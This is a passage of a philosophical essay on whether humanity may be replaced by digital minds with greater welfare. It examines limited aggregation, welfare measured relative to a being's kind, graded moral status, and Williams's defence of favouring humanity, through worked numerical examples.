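5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

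Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth part. To decide whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one, Voorhoeve imagines being the person with the weaker claim and asks whether that person could permissibly put herself first. If I can either cure my own paraplegia or save a stranger's life, it would be admirable to save the stranger, but I don't have to. My claim is therefore relevant to the stranger's. But I must not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to be spared a headache is irrelevant, and no number of such claims can outweigh a life.

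### What one human gains from this

Suppose we can use some electricity either to keep a human patient alive or to make ten million existing digital minds slightly happier. The patient would lose 1 unit of future welfare by dying, and each digital mind would gain 0.001 units. On the total view, we should help the digital minds, because their combined gain is 10,000 times the patient's loss. On pairwise comparison, we should save the patient, because her claim is a thousand times as strong as any one of theirs, and this would be true even if there were ten trillion of them. Limited aggregation also favors the patient, as long as it would be wrong for any digital mind to let her die for such a small gain.

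This answers one form of the argument from numbers, but not the form in which each digital mind has as much to lose as a human. If ten digital minds and one human would all die without the electricity, and each has a future welfare of 1, only Taurek would give the human an even chance of survival. Kamm's method balances the human's claim against that of one digital mind, and the claims of the other nine then decide the matter in the digital minds' favor.

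Contractualists have a further argument when the digital minds don't exist yet. If we never create the ten blissful minds of the running example, no one can complain that we left them out, whereas if we create them and let them take a human's resources, that human can complain.

Person-affecting theorists reach the same verdict for a similar reason, but their claim is usually about which outcomes are better, while contractualists' is about what we owe to each other. A contractualist can therefore agree that a universe full of blissful digital minds would be better than a lifeless one, and still deny that we owe it to anyone to create that universe. Like strong person-affecting views, though, contractualism gives us no duty to our descendants to ensure they exist, and it protects humans much less once the digital minds have been built.

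### When a digital mind has the strongest claim

In all the cases where these views protect humans, a human has at least as much to lose as anyone else. Now suppose a power failure threatens one digital mind and a group of humans, and we can save only the mind or the group. If saved, each human would live another 40 years and the digital mind another 5,000 subjective years (years as it experiences them). A year is equally good for all of them.

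If we add up the years, 125 humans have as much at stake as the digital mind, and 126 outweigh it. If we instead favor whoever has the strongest claim, the digital mind outweighs all eight billion people on Earth. Limited aggregation can have the same result. Suppose that a claim is irrelevant if it is less than a hundredth as strong as the strongest one. Each human's claim is 1/125 as strong as the digital mind's, so no number of humans can outweigh it. Someone who tries to protect humans by refusing to add up claims may therefore protect them less than a utilitarian would.

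The fixed cut-off also lets a tiny difference in welfare determine whether a claim counts at all. In the running example, each digital mind has a welfare of 100 and the human has 1, so the human's claim is just strong enough to be relevant, and 101 humans outweigh one digital mind. If the digital mind's welfare were 101, the human's claim would be irrelevant, and no number of humans would outweigh the digital mind.

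One online critic of limited aggregation gives a more extreme case, in which a being that will live for a trillion years has slightly blurred vision for a few minutes every morning. A doctor can either cure it or spare a patient several days of agony as bad as torture. If small benefits add up within a life, a long enough life gives the being the stronger claim. If we multiply its lifespan by a hundred, the patient's claim falls below the cut-off, so the doctor should cure the blurred vision rather than save any number of people from agony. The critic finds this far worse than favouring the being over a single patient. It follows from a view common among opponents of aggregation, that we may add up benefits freely within a life but not always across lives.

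Voorhoeve's test works better here than a fixed cut-off. A person facing days of agony may surely put her relief ahead of a stranger's clear vision, however many mornings the stranger has left. Similarly, a human with 40 years to live may save herself rather than a digital mind with 5,000, because morality doesn't normally require us to die for strangers who would live longer. The human's claim is therefore relevant, and 126 humans can again outweigh the digital mind.

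But this only brings us back to the utilitarian's answer that one digital mind outweighs 124 humans. The test also gives less protection to humans who would lose less than their lives. If I could save a stranger's 5,000 years by giving up the last month of my own life, I might well have to do it. In that case, my claim to that month is irrelevant under the test, and we ought to save the digital mind even if doing so took a month from each of eight billion people, a total of about 670 million years.

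### Three ways to weaken the digital mind's claim

A defender of limited aggregation could keep the cut-off of a hundredth but measure the claims differently. The table shows how many humans, each with 40 years to live, would then outweigh the digital mind.

| How we measure claims | Humans needed |
|---|---|
| Whole lives, in years | No number is enough |
| Single moments instead of lives | 126 |
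| Whole lives, with every claim capped at 100 years | 3 |
| Whole lives, with each human year counted 1.25 times because humans are worse off | 101 |

The online critic prefers to compare moments. A moment of agony is far worse than a moment of blurred vision, so the patient in the doctor's case has the stronger claim however long the other being lives. In the power failure, every moment of life is equally good, so all of them are relevant and we add them up.

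Comparing moments instead of persons works if the digital mind's life is longer than ours, but not if it is more intense. Suppose the digital mind would live for only 40 years, with each moment 125 times as good as a human's. No number of human moments could then outweigh one of its moments, so we should give it one more second of bliss rather than save any number of human lives. Comparing moments also gives up the idea that started the debate, that persons are what matters and that a later benefit can compensate the same person for an earlier loss. And if moments have claims, it is hard to explain why death is bad, because the moments a dead person misses never exist. A contractualist who thinks merely possible minds have no claims should presumably say the same about merely possible moments.

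Capping claims avoids the problem with intensity. If no claim can be stronger than a claim to 100 years of human life, three humans outweigh the digital mind. But a cap implies that a gain of 5,000 years matters no more than a gain of 100, which seems unfair to a mind that would enjoy those years. A cap also doesn't address the argument from numbers, because ten digital minds would still outweigh one human even if we capped their claims at the human level of 40 years.

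We could leave the strength of claims uncapped and say that every sufficiently serious claim is relevant to every other claim, however strong. Some philosophers set the threshold for seriousness at whatever a person needs to live a good life. Claims to 40 more years of life would surely pass it, so 126 humans would be enough to outweigh the digital mind's claim. But claims just below the threshold would still face the original problem. If the threshold were ten years of life, no number of humans who would each lose nine years could outweigh the digital mind.

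The third approach is to give extra weight to the claims of the worse off, as Voorhoeve does. If the digital mind has already lived for a thousand happy years, a human can reasonably say that her need is greater. Counting each of her years 1.25 times would make her claim just strong enough to be relevant. However, if we delete a digital mind created yesterday, its one-day life will have gone worse as a whole than the life of almost any human adult. Priority for the worse off would then strengthen its claim instead of ours. The weight needed also grows with the digital mind's lifespan. If it has 500,000 years to live, each human year would have to count 125 times to make the human's claim relevant.

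### Horton's dilemma

Limited aggregation also has problems unrelated to long lives. Parfit pointed out that refusing to add up small benefits can make everyone worse off. Suppose that in a community of just over a million people, we choose once for each person whether to give that person an extra year of life or everyone else an extra minute. Everyone gains one year if we always choose the year, but two if we always choose the minutes. Digital minds that share hardware might face choices like this all the time.

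Other problems arise when people on the same side have claims of different strengths. Tomlin (2017) shows in *On Limited Aggregation* that, on one reading of Voorhoeve's principle, adding ten people with the same mild impairment to each of two groups can change which group we ought to save. The added people in each group face different opposing claims, so their own claims can be relevant in one group and irrelevant in the other. Mann defends limited aggregation against this and other criticisms in *The relevance view*.

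Joe Horton posed what he called a fatal dilemma for all such views. Hart restates it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* with four groups. Group A is one person facing death, B is five people who will each lose a limb, C is a hundred people facing paraplegia, and D is a thousand people who will each lose a finger. A lost finger is too minor to count against a death, but every other pair of claims is close enough in strength for the numbers to count. Hart assumes that two claims at one level of severity equal one at the next level up, so four lost limbs equal one death.

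| Choice | Whom we should save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | A | Fingers are irrelevant to death |
| A or B | B | Five limbs outweigh one death |
| C or D | D | A thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia |
| C or B | C | C has more people and stronger claims |

Suppose we are about to save A rather than D when C joins A and B joins D. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs now cancel out the death and the fingers then outweigh the paraplegia, so we should switch to saving B and D. On this first horn of the dilemma, the side that gained more people with stronger claims now loses, and Hart agrees that no acceptable theory can have this result.

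To avoid the first horn, we must save A and C. But A loses to B and C loses to D, so on the second horn two groups that lose separately win when combined. Hart thinks every version of limited aggregation has this consequence, but he doesn't find it devastating. A football team can have the weaker player in every position and still win because its players combine well. He thinks claims can also affect one another, and he proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the combined case, the paraplegia claims then cancel the limb claims. Nothing is left to outweigh the death, so the finger claims remain irrelevant.

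Horton had anticipated this kind of reply. He imagines one pair of buttons for choosing between A and B, and another pair for choosing between C and D. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should apparently save B and then D, but if they were slightly longer, you could save A and C. Hart answers that what matters is whether one choice limits the other, not how long your arms are. If you are free to choose separately in each pair, you should treat the choices as separate and save B and D. If a wiring fault forces you to save either A and C or B and D, you face a single choice and should save A and C.

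This answer still implies, strangely, that losing options we should have rejected anyway can change what we ought to do. The wiring fault only removes two options, saving A and D or saving B and C, and neither was the right choice before. The same problem could arise with replacement if digital minds took over human resources through thousands of separate decisions. Limited aggregation might imply that each decision is permissible but that a single treaty with the same result is wrong.

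Voorhoeve defends this kind of dependence on options we don't choose. Suppose you may keep your spare room empty rather than host an asylum seeker. If you have promised the room to a friend, you may still give it to the asylum seeker instead, but you may no longer keep it empty. The promise affects whether you may keep the room empty, even though your friend doesn't get it in either case. Such dependence therefore isn't always irrational, but it's less clear that it makes sense when all the reasons come from what people stand to lose. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, also objects that Voorhoeve's theory leads to circular choices. In Hart's example, the theory implies that we should save B rather than A, C rather than B, D rather than C, and A rather than D.

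*Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) proposes a more modest version, which keeps only the idea that very strong individual claims sometimes make it wrong to bring about the best outcome. This might avoid some of the puzzles, but it wouldn't help humans if a digital mind had the very strong claim.

### Claims under risk

In practice we rarely know whether a rescue will succeed. *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (Steuwer 2021) distinguishes two ways to handle this. On the ex ante approach, we discount each person's claim by the chance that we will fail to help them. On the ex post approach, we look at the claims people would have in each possible outcome. If one of a hundred miners is trapped and we don't know which, each miner has only a small ex ante claim to a rescue, but we know somebody will die without one.

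The two approaches can disagree sharply about digital minds. Suppose we have an 80% chance of saving the digital mind with 5,000 years to live, but are sure we can save the humans. On the ex ante approach, the digital mind's claim is worth 4,000 expected years. With a cut-off of a hundredth, a human's claim to 40 years is now just relevant, and 101 humans outweigh the digital mind. If the chance were 81%, no number of humans would outweigh it, because each human's claim would fall below the cut-off of 40.5 years.

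On one ex post approach, we decide which claims are relevant within each possible outcome, and then discount them by that outcome's probability. If the rescue would fail, the digital mind has nothing at stake, so the humans' claims count. If the chance of failure is 0.1%, each human has a discounted claim of only 0.04 years, but 124,876 humans together outweigh the digital mind's discounted claim of 4,995 years. If the rescue were certain to work, no number of humans would be enough, so a very slight doubt about it can change the verdict.

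We could instead let claims in one outcome affect which claims are relevant in another. Steuwer argues that neither way of building an ex post view is plausible, which strengthens the case for the ex ante approach. But the ex ante approach also has a serious problem, because it gives very little weight to small risks that threaten huge numbers of people.

### The far future

Longtermists hold that in many decisions we should do whatever makes the very long-run future go best. Their argument relies on adding up people's claims, since we can usually change any future person's prospects only slightly, but there may be trillions of them. To illustrate the conflict, Curran imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients or fund research on AI security. A hundred million people each have a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe,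 and the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

On the ex ante approach, each of the hundred million has a claim to avoid a one-in-two-million chance of death. None of them could permissibly let a stranger die to avoid so small a risk, so their claims are irrelevant and we should save the ten patients. The ex post approach gives the same answer because the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so we can't say that 50 people will die without the research. If each person's risk were independent, about 50 people would die, and limited aggregation could favour the research.

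Curran admits that this reasoning can seem absurd. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing ten million people, and we can either make the city safe or cure one dying patient. The expected loss from the volcano is 5,000 lives, but each resident's claim is only 1/2,000 as strong as the patient's, so the reasoning favours curing the patient. She replies that a government can justify a programme of protection against natural disasters, because disasters happen often enough that we should expect the programme to save someone eventually. That seems right for volcanoes and floods, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

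Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, argues that the conflict arises even without risk. In his example, Lisa can spend a million dollars either on saving one life or on a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Someone who denies that many minor ailments can add up to outweigh a life will tell her to save the one person. Heikkinen suggests that the survival of humanity may be like the foundation, because it would produce a vast number of moderate benefits over a very long time. He thinks being brought into existence is plausibly a benefit, but a smaller one than being freed from extreme poverty. If so, helping the poor may take priority over preventing human extinction, however many people would otherwise live.

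The same reasoning counts against sacrificing people now to bring about a vast digital civilization, so long as each digital mind would get only a moderate benefit from existing. It doesn't apply to super-beneficiaries. If being created is a benefit, 5,000 happy years would benefit a digital mind much more than escaping poverty for the rest of a human life would benefit a person. A single possible digital mind could then have a stronger claim than any living person, and perhaps no number of living people could outweigh it. Opponents of aggregation can avoid this by denying that merely possible minds have claims, as contractualists do, but that protects humans only until somebody creates the minds.

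## Should welfare be measured against what a being's own kind can reach?

A digital mind can have a stronger claim than a human because it has more welfare to gain or lose. But we usually judge a life partly by what that kind of being can reach. A contented dog isn't badly off, but a human whose life held nothing more than the dog's would be. If we judged digital minds the same way, one with a welfare of 100 might just have a good life for its kind, and its welfare might count for no more than a human's welfare of 1.

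Two different ideas could support this conclusion. One is that we should measure a being's welfare as a share of what it, or its species, can attain. The other is Nicholas Agar's species-relativism, which holds that experiences worth having for one kind of being may lack value for another.

### Welfare and fortune

In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its "fortune", which is how well it is doing by the standard appropriate to it. He needs the distinction because many people think we owe extra help to anyone who is badly off. If low welfare were enough to make someone badly off, we would owe this help to almost every animal. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart is said to have let his cat have his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat. Few of us feel this way, and McMahan explains this by saying that a healthy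 dog or cat has low welfare but isn't unfortunate.

In 2005 Peter Vallentyne used a similar idea to answer a problem for egalitarians. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* explains that if everyone's welfare should be equal, including animals', we should transfer a great deal from humans to animals. Vallentyne calls this the Problematic Conclusion. He suggests equalising fortune instead, meaning welfare relative to cognitive capacities. Humans have greater capacities than mice, so we need more welfare to be equally fortunate and can keep more of our resources.

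This doesn't make either philosopher an opponent of replacement. McMahan thinks we rank beings as higher or lower by their psychological capacities, and separately ask how well each is doing given the capacities it has. He thinks that we aren't unfortunate for not being gods, but that it would still be better to be a higher form of being, whose life might be more worth living. He could therefore agree that the human and digital minds in the running example are equally fortunate, and still say that the digital minds have better lives. A critic of replacement has to go further and claim that only fortune matters when we compare populations.

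One reason to go further is Aristotle's old idea that a good life consists in realising one's essential nature. On this view, a being's welfare is the share of its potential that it realises. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could flourish at least as fully as humans, and probably somewhat more, but they find it unclear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. If there is no such thing, then on this view no being could have a hundred times the welfare of a happy human.

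### Counting shares instead of welfare

Suppose a human's welfare can reach at most 1.25 and a digital mind's at most 125. The happy human, at 1, and each digital mind, at 100, then have 80% of the welfare they could reach. If we count these shares instead of absolute welfare, each life has the same value and the argument from intensity no longer applies. But the ten digital minds have a total of 8 and the human has 0.8, so the digital minds still outweigh the human by 10 to 1.

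The human would rank higher only if each digital mind reached less than 8% of its capacity. A digital mind with a welfare of 100 would then have to be capable of more than 1,250. It would be odd for a life to lose nearly all its value because the being living it could in principle have been even happier.

Measuring welfare as a share of what a being can reach can also strengthen the argument from numbers. Imagine a hundred very simple minds, each with a welfare of 0.005. On the total view, they are together worth half as much as one happy human. But if the most such a mind can reach is 0.00625, each has 80% of its maximum, and together they outweigh a human who also has 80% by 100 to 1. By this measure, the best future would be filled with very simple minds that were easy to satisfy.

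The results for suffering are worse. If the scale is symmetrical, a digital mind with a welfare of −100 has the same score as a human with a welfare of −1. We would then have no more reason to prevent the digital mind's misery than the human's, though it is a hundred times as bad. A critic could measure happiness as a share of what a being's kind can reach and use ordinary welfare for suffering, but this seems hard to justify if the value of a being's happiness depends on its kind.

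### Shares and limits on adding up

In the running example, counting shares doesn't answer the argument from numbers, even if we also refuse to add up claims. If all eleven individuals would die without the electricity, each stands to lose the same share of a full life, so their claims are equally strong. Limited aggregation lets equal claims add up, so we should save the ten. If we instead compare claims strictly in pairs, the result is a tie, and if we break the tie by numbers, we should again save the ten.

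The combination is more useful when humans outnumber digital minds. In the power failure discussed earlier, one digital mind would lose 5,000 subjective years and each human 40, and on some versions of limited aggregation no number of humans could outweigh the digital mind. But if a full life is 10,000 years for the digital mind and 80 for a human, each would lose half a life, so two humans would outweigh the digital mind.

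This measure removes the worst problem that opponents of aggregation face with long-lived minds. But if a full life for a mouse is two years, it also implies that two mice that would each lose a year outweigh a human who would lose 40.

### Mice below us and digital minds above

If we measure welfare as a share of what a being's kind can reach, and a hundred mice could live on the resources of one human, a world of mice would be a hundred times as good as a world of humans doing equally well for their kind. The total view has a milder version of this problem. O'Brien, in *Totalism, animals and the repugnant conclusion*, points out that it ranks a large enough population of animals with lives barely worth living above a smaller population of happier humans. On the total view, which species we should favour depends on how efficiently each turns resources into welfare. If we count shares, it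 depends only on how few resources an animal needs to stay near the top of its own range, so we would probably have to favour the smallest creatures with any welfare.

The natural reply is that humans matter more than mice because we are capable of more, such as having deep friendships, creating works of art and understanding the world. By the same reasoning, a digital mind would matter more than we do if it were capable of more than us, and it might be capable of much that we can't even imagine.

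This extends a well-known argument about consistency. According to McMahan, James Rachels inferred that if we may treat an animal a certain way because it lacks some properties, then, other things being equal, we may treat a human who lacks them the same way. Philosophers usually apply this to humans with severe cognitive disabilities, and most conclude that we should treat animals better. But if digital minds have important properties that all humans lack, the inference applies to all humans.

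McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people think we may, and perhaps must, kill an adult chimpanzee if transplanting its organs would save an adult human. If our greater capacities justify this, a mind that exceeds us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees could apparently be justified in killing one of us to save itself. We could instead say that the chimpanzee has a weaker claim because it isn't human, but that appeals to species membership rather than capacity.

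Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, challenges the argument that no number of benefits to shrimp or insects can outweigh saving a human life because creatures with tiny welfare ranges can receive only tiny benefits. He imagines a species whose welfare range is so large that ours is tiny in comparison. By the same argument, saving one member of that species would outweigh saving any number of humans.

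Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong. In one of his cases, we can either give a member of that species a benefit about a million times as large as the greatest human benefit, or give the greatest human benefit to a billion people. The humans would gain about a thousand times as much in total, yet the argument implies that we should ignore them. He concludes that a benefit can still matter even if it is tiny compared with another, and that enough benefits to small animals can outweigh even a human life.

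He adds that we can trust our judgment about this imaginary species because, as far as we know, we have almost no personal stake in it. That reason will be weaker if anyone builds super-beneficiaries. But he claims only that *some* number of humans can outweigh the other being, and he allows that it might take more than a million.

Lohmar wants to explain why many animal lives could outweigh a human life even though many human headaches couldn't. Measuring each loss as a share of what that being's life can contain would give both results, because a headache is a tiny share of a human life, while a shrimp that dies loses everything it has. This is probably the best argument for using shares to decide which claims are relevant, and it doesn't require us to say that a shrimp's life is worth as much as a human's.

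### Kagan's graded moral status

Shelly Kagan offers a way to favour humans over mice without measuring welfare as a share of what each kind can reach. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he rejects unitarianism, the view that similar interests count equally whoever has them. He argues that we should weight a being's interests by its moral status, and that this status depends on its psychological capacities and potential.

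One of Kagan's arguments starts from the idea that the distribution of welfare matters as well as the total. Crummett reports his example of a world in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. Suppose we should give priority to the worse off. A thriving mouse with a welfare of 0.009 is worse off than a miserable human with a welfare of 0.1, so if their welfare matters equally, we should give the next unit of welfare to the mouse. Kagan finds this unacceptable but still wants to hold that fair distribution matters, so he concludes that the mouse has a lower moral status.

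If status keeps rising with capacity, digital minds may have a higher status than ours. The table below assumes that a mouse's maximum welfare is 0.01, and that the mouse, the human and the digital mind are each at 80% of their maximum. For simplicity, it sets status equal to maximum welfare, though Kagan's account doesn't tie status to welfare in this way.

| How we count each life | Mouse | Human | Digital mind | Ten digital minds against one human |
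|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.008 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share of maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 to 1 |
| Welfare × status | 0.00008 | 1.25 | 12,500 | 100,000 to 1 |
| Share × status | 0.008 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share × status, with status capped at the human level | 0.008 | 1 | 1 | 10 to 1 |

Weighting welfare by status makes the case for replacement a hundred times stronger, because the digital minds' greater capacities increase both their welfare and the weight it receives. In Shulman and Bostrom's terms, they are both super-beneficiaries and super-patients.

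The fourth row shows why a critic who counts shares can't simply use status to rank humans above mice. A being's share is its welfare divided by its maximum, so multiplying the share by a status proportional to that maximum gives back the being's welfare, which returns the critic to the total view. To rank humans above mice without ranking digital minds above humans, the critic needs a status that rises with maximum welfare up to the human level and then stays flat.

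*All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) rejects two of Kagan's premises, that moral standing ultimately depends on agency and that unitarianism, the view that similar interests count equally, demands too much of us. If unitarianism is true, digital minds have no higher moral status than humans, and humans have no higher status than mice.

### Is there a ceiling on moral status?

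Most of us already believe in something like a ceiling on moral status. We don't think it is worse to kill people who are much more rational or reflective than others. Allen Buchanan similarly argues that enhancing the characteristics that make someone a person would produce an enhanced person, not a being with a higher status than a person. On this view, status depends on crossing a threshold, so a digital mind far past it would have no higher status than humans, who have also crossed it.

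McMahan tests this by imagining "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, have a greater capacity for welfare, and exceed us in psychological capacities by more than we exceed the highest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only when nothing else would save roughly a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it not implausible that saving 900 supra-persons would justify killing one of us, while it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us to justify killing one of them. There might then be a second threshold, with supra-persons above it and us below.

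McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of our existing capacities wouldn't raise a being's status. But the capacities that seem to set us apart from animals, such as self-consciousness and acting for reasons, probably emerged from improvements to capacities that animals have. Further improvements might produce other new capacities. Supra-persons might have the kind of free will that many people wrongly believe we have, or might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he thinks the idea of a single threshold, with all of us safely above it, looks "too congenial to be true".

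His suspicion seems fair, but it is not an argument against the ceiling, because a threshold can suit us and still be real. The defender needs to explain why status rises up to our level and no further. Moral agency is an obvious candidate, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre's article objects that the capacities it requires also come in degrees, so any cut-off seems arbitrary.

A ceiling also helps humans less than it may seem to. Ten digital minds with the same status as the human still outweigh the human by 1,000 to 1 if we count welfare, and by 10 to 1 if we count shares, though in that case the ceiling does solve the problem with mice. Equal status may protect us from being killed for the digital minds' benefit, but it gives us no reason to prefer human successors.

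### Which kind does a designed mind belong to?

So far we have assumed that we know what each being could attain. This is hard enough to decide for animals and humans. McMahan considers several standards for judging whether someone is unfortunate.

| Account | We compare a being's welfare with what is possible given... | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Species Norm | the capacities typical of its species | A chimpanzee that once had a child's intellect and lost it would not be unfortunate |
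| Individual Possibility | the best capacities it could have been born with | If genetic enhancement is possible, all of us are unfortunate |
| Peak Capacity | the best capacities it has ever had | An infant with early brain damage would not be unfortunate |
| Native Potential | the best capacities it has had, or had an inborn potential for | It is unclear which potential is inborn |

McMahan rejects the Species Norm Account, though he thinks most people favour it. In his main counterexample, genetic engineers give a chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage later reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly with the others. It has clearly suffered a misfortune, yet by the account's standard it is doing fine. McMahan then imagines that clever chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones, which raises the species norm.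 The account then implies that the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, even though their lives have not changed.

Software developers could produce the same result every few months by releasing a better version of a digital mind. If we compare a digital mind with others of its type, each release could suddenly turn a flourishing mind into an unfortunate one. If we treat each version as its own kind, a developer could prevent this by changing the version number.

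McMahan tentatively prefers the Native Potential Account, on which the standard is the individual's own inborn potential. He admits that he can't say exactly where that potential ends. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. We are less willing to say that a person has a potential that only extra brain tissue could bring out. For a digital mind, extra memory and processing power may be routine. If such upgrades count towards its potential, almost every digital mind falls far short of what it could be, and many will count as unfortunate. If they don't count, the original design sets the standard, and a developer can make a mind more fortunate by building it with a lower maximum.

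Suppose we follow Vallentyne and aim for equal fortune, measured by how much of its possible welfare a being has reached. If a digital mind has a welfare of 50 and could have reached 125, while a human has 1 and could have reached 1.25, the digital mind is at 40% and the human at 80%. Equalizing fortune would then mean helping the digital mind, even though its life is already fifty times as good. The proposal that keeps us from having to favor mice over humans can therefore require us to favor more capable minds over humans.

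Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan should accept species as a legitimate comparison class because McMahan already allows comparisons with others to affect whether someone is deprived. On McMahan's view, if everyone else's mental capacities increased overnight and yours didn't, you would be unfortunate, partly because others would leave you behind and partly because you identify with them. But if you lived in an isolated colony and only people on distant Earth had changed, you probably wouldn't feel unfortunate at all.

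But McMahan thinks such comparisons depend on which group a person happens to identify with, and are too arbitrary to settle questions of justice. They also might not favour humans, because people who lived and worked with digital minds might come to measure themselves against those minds and see their own lives as deprived.

### Agar's species-relativism

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that some experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. This is a claim about what is good for different kinds of being, not about how to measure it. He uses it to oppose radical enhancement. Posthumans' experiences might be wonderful for them, but it doesn't follow that we would gain anything by becoming like them.

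If he is right, enhancement offers existing people less than it seems. If someone offers to raise a living human's welfare from 1 to 100, a species-relativist will ask whether whatever produces the 100 is good for a human at all.

McMahan's chimpanzee is a problem for this reply because losing human-like thought seems bad for a chimpanzee that has it, even though such thought isn't typical of chimpanzees. A relativist could say that the engineers had turned the animal into a different kind of being. But then enhancement could also turn a human into a being for whom posthuman experiences are good, and the relativist would have to explain why changing kinds would be bad for that human.

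Replacement is different, because nobody claims that the human would benefit. Agar's relativism allows that a digital mind's experiences have great value for that mind, and its welfare of 100 in the running example means only that. We may be unable to share or even understand its joys, but a bat's pleasures are foreign to us too, and we don't think they are worthless to the bat.

A relativist could go further and say that whole outcomes are better or worse only from the standpoint of some species. The human future would be better from our standpoint, the digital future would be better from the digital minds' standpoint, and neither would be better overall. This blocks the argument for replacement, because there is no neutral total to maximize. But it gives the digital minds as good a reason to prefer their future as we have to prefer ours, and it doesn't explain why an individual should judge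 from the standpoint of a species instead of a family, a nation or all beings with welfare.

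## May human beings favour humanity over better-off successors?

Most people think that a parent may save her own child from a fire rather than two strangers. It is enough that the child is hers, even if she doesn't believe that her child's life is worth more than theirs. Perhaps human beings may favour humanity over digital minds for a similar reason. Someone who argues this way can grant that the ten digital minds in the running example have a thousand times the human's welfare, and even that a neutral judge would have to prefer them, but would reply that human beings aren't neutral judges.

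### Williams on the human point of view

Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, gives the best-known defence of favouring our own species. He first argues that the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter much or little. He therefore thinks Renaissance humanists, who believed that human beings mattered a great deal to the universe, made the same mistake as Bertrand Russell, who wrote as if we mattered pitifully little. Human beings can still be "more important to us", and Williams thinks our special concern for them need express no more than that.

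Critics call this concern "speciesism". According to *Science and Speciesism*, the term dates from the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. He defined it as a bias in favour of members of one's own species and against members of others, on the model of racism and sexism. Williams distinguishes this concern from racism because racists have seldom treated skin colour as a reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that the other group was less intelligent or less moral. But if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, that fact alone is enough for us to send help. Williams grants that our concern could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

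Singer, one of the critics, holds that killing a human being is usually more serious than killing an animal because most humans are rational and self-aware. Williams also asks why these properties should count when being human doesn't. If the critics answer that we value these properties, then we value human beings too. If they say instead that a world containing these properties is simply better, they are again judging importance on a cosmic scale.

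This argument is less convincing about welfare. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* object that we can take the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics without adopting a cosmic point of view. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and a digital mind's joy would be good for that mind. Williams could accept this and still ask how much reason it gives the rest of us to act.

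Bernard Williams thinks nobody could really care about all suffering equally. He argues that an impartial observer who felt every creature's pain as vividly as we feel our own would find it unendurable, and that anyone guided by that experience would want to annihilate the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports that both Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu consider this a straw man because the observer counts only suffering. Their objection matters here because the argument for replacement is mostly about happiness. An observer who also felt every joy might want to fill the planet with blissful minds instead of destroying it.

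### Which side are you on?

Williams ends with a story about benevolent, reasonable aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species makes societies unstable, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, while others resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity", much as an ethnic group might resist being absorbed by a larger one. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, and Williams thinks we already rely on this idea whenever we give human beings special consideration.

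Now suppose the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. The collaborators can hardly object, because their reluctance might be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Williams's question reminds people who accept replacement that they are proposing the end of their own kind, not just ranking two populations. But it doesn't show that they should put loyalty to humanity first. We could ask a soldier in an unjust army the same question, and he might be right to desert. Williams himself says that we can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, and that such loyalties often come with lies and violence.

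Digital minds would also weaken Williams's contrast with racism. That contrast relies partly on the fact that animals can't ask us for a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks that is the only question about people of other races is already prejudiced. Williams adds that anyone who took the same attitude to the aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem. Digital minds could demand a justification too, and they could appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Williams doesn't conclude that we should then give up our loyalty. He suggests that two kinds of being too different to share a life might agree to live apart and not attack each other.

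### Singer and Savulescu reply

Singer replies to Williams that ethics requires us to rise above such loyalties. According to a review of the collection *Peter Singer Under Fire* in The New York Review of Books, Singer thinks we make moral judgments from what Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". He uses the phrase as a metaphor for our own ability to care equally about all sentient beings.

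He takes his account of moral judgment from R. M. Hare. If I say that I ought to keep the electricity that ten digital minds need, I must be willing for everyone to do the same in every similar case, including those in which I am one of the digital minds. Once I imagine myself in all eleven positions, I will presumably prefer that the ten minds get the electricity.

This doesn't require a cosmic scale, but it also gives someone who doesn't care about the impartial viewpoint no reason to adopt it. Hare doesn't think reason requires us to make moral judgments, and Singer is drawn to the view that all our reasons depend on our desires. If so, a human who refuses to make way for happier minds may be acting wrongly but needn't be irrational. In that case, Singer and Williams disagree mainly about whether loyalty to humanity is part of ethics or competes with it.

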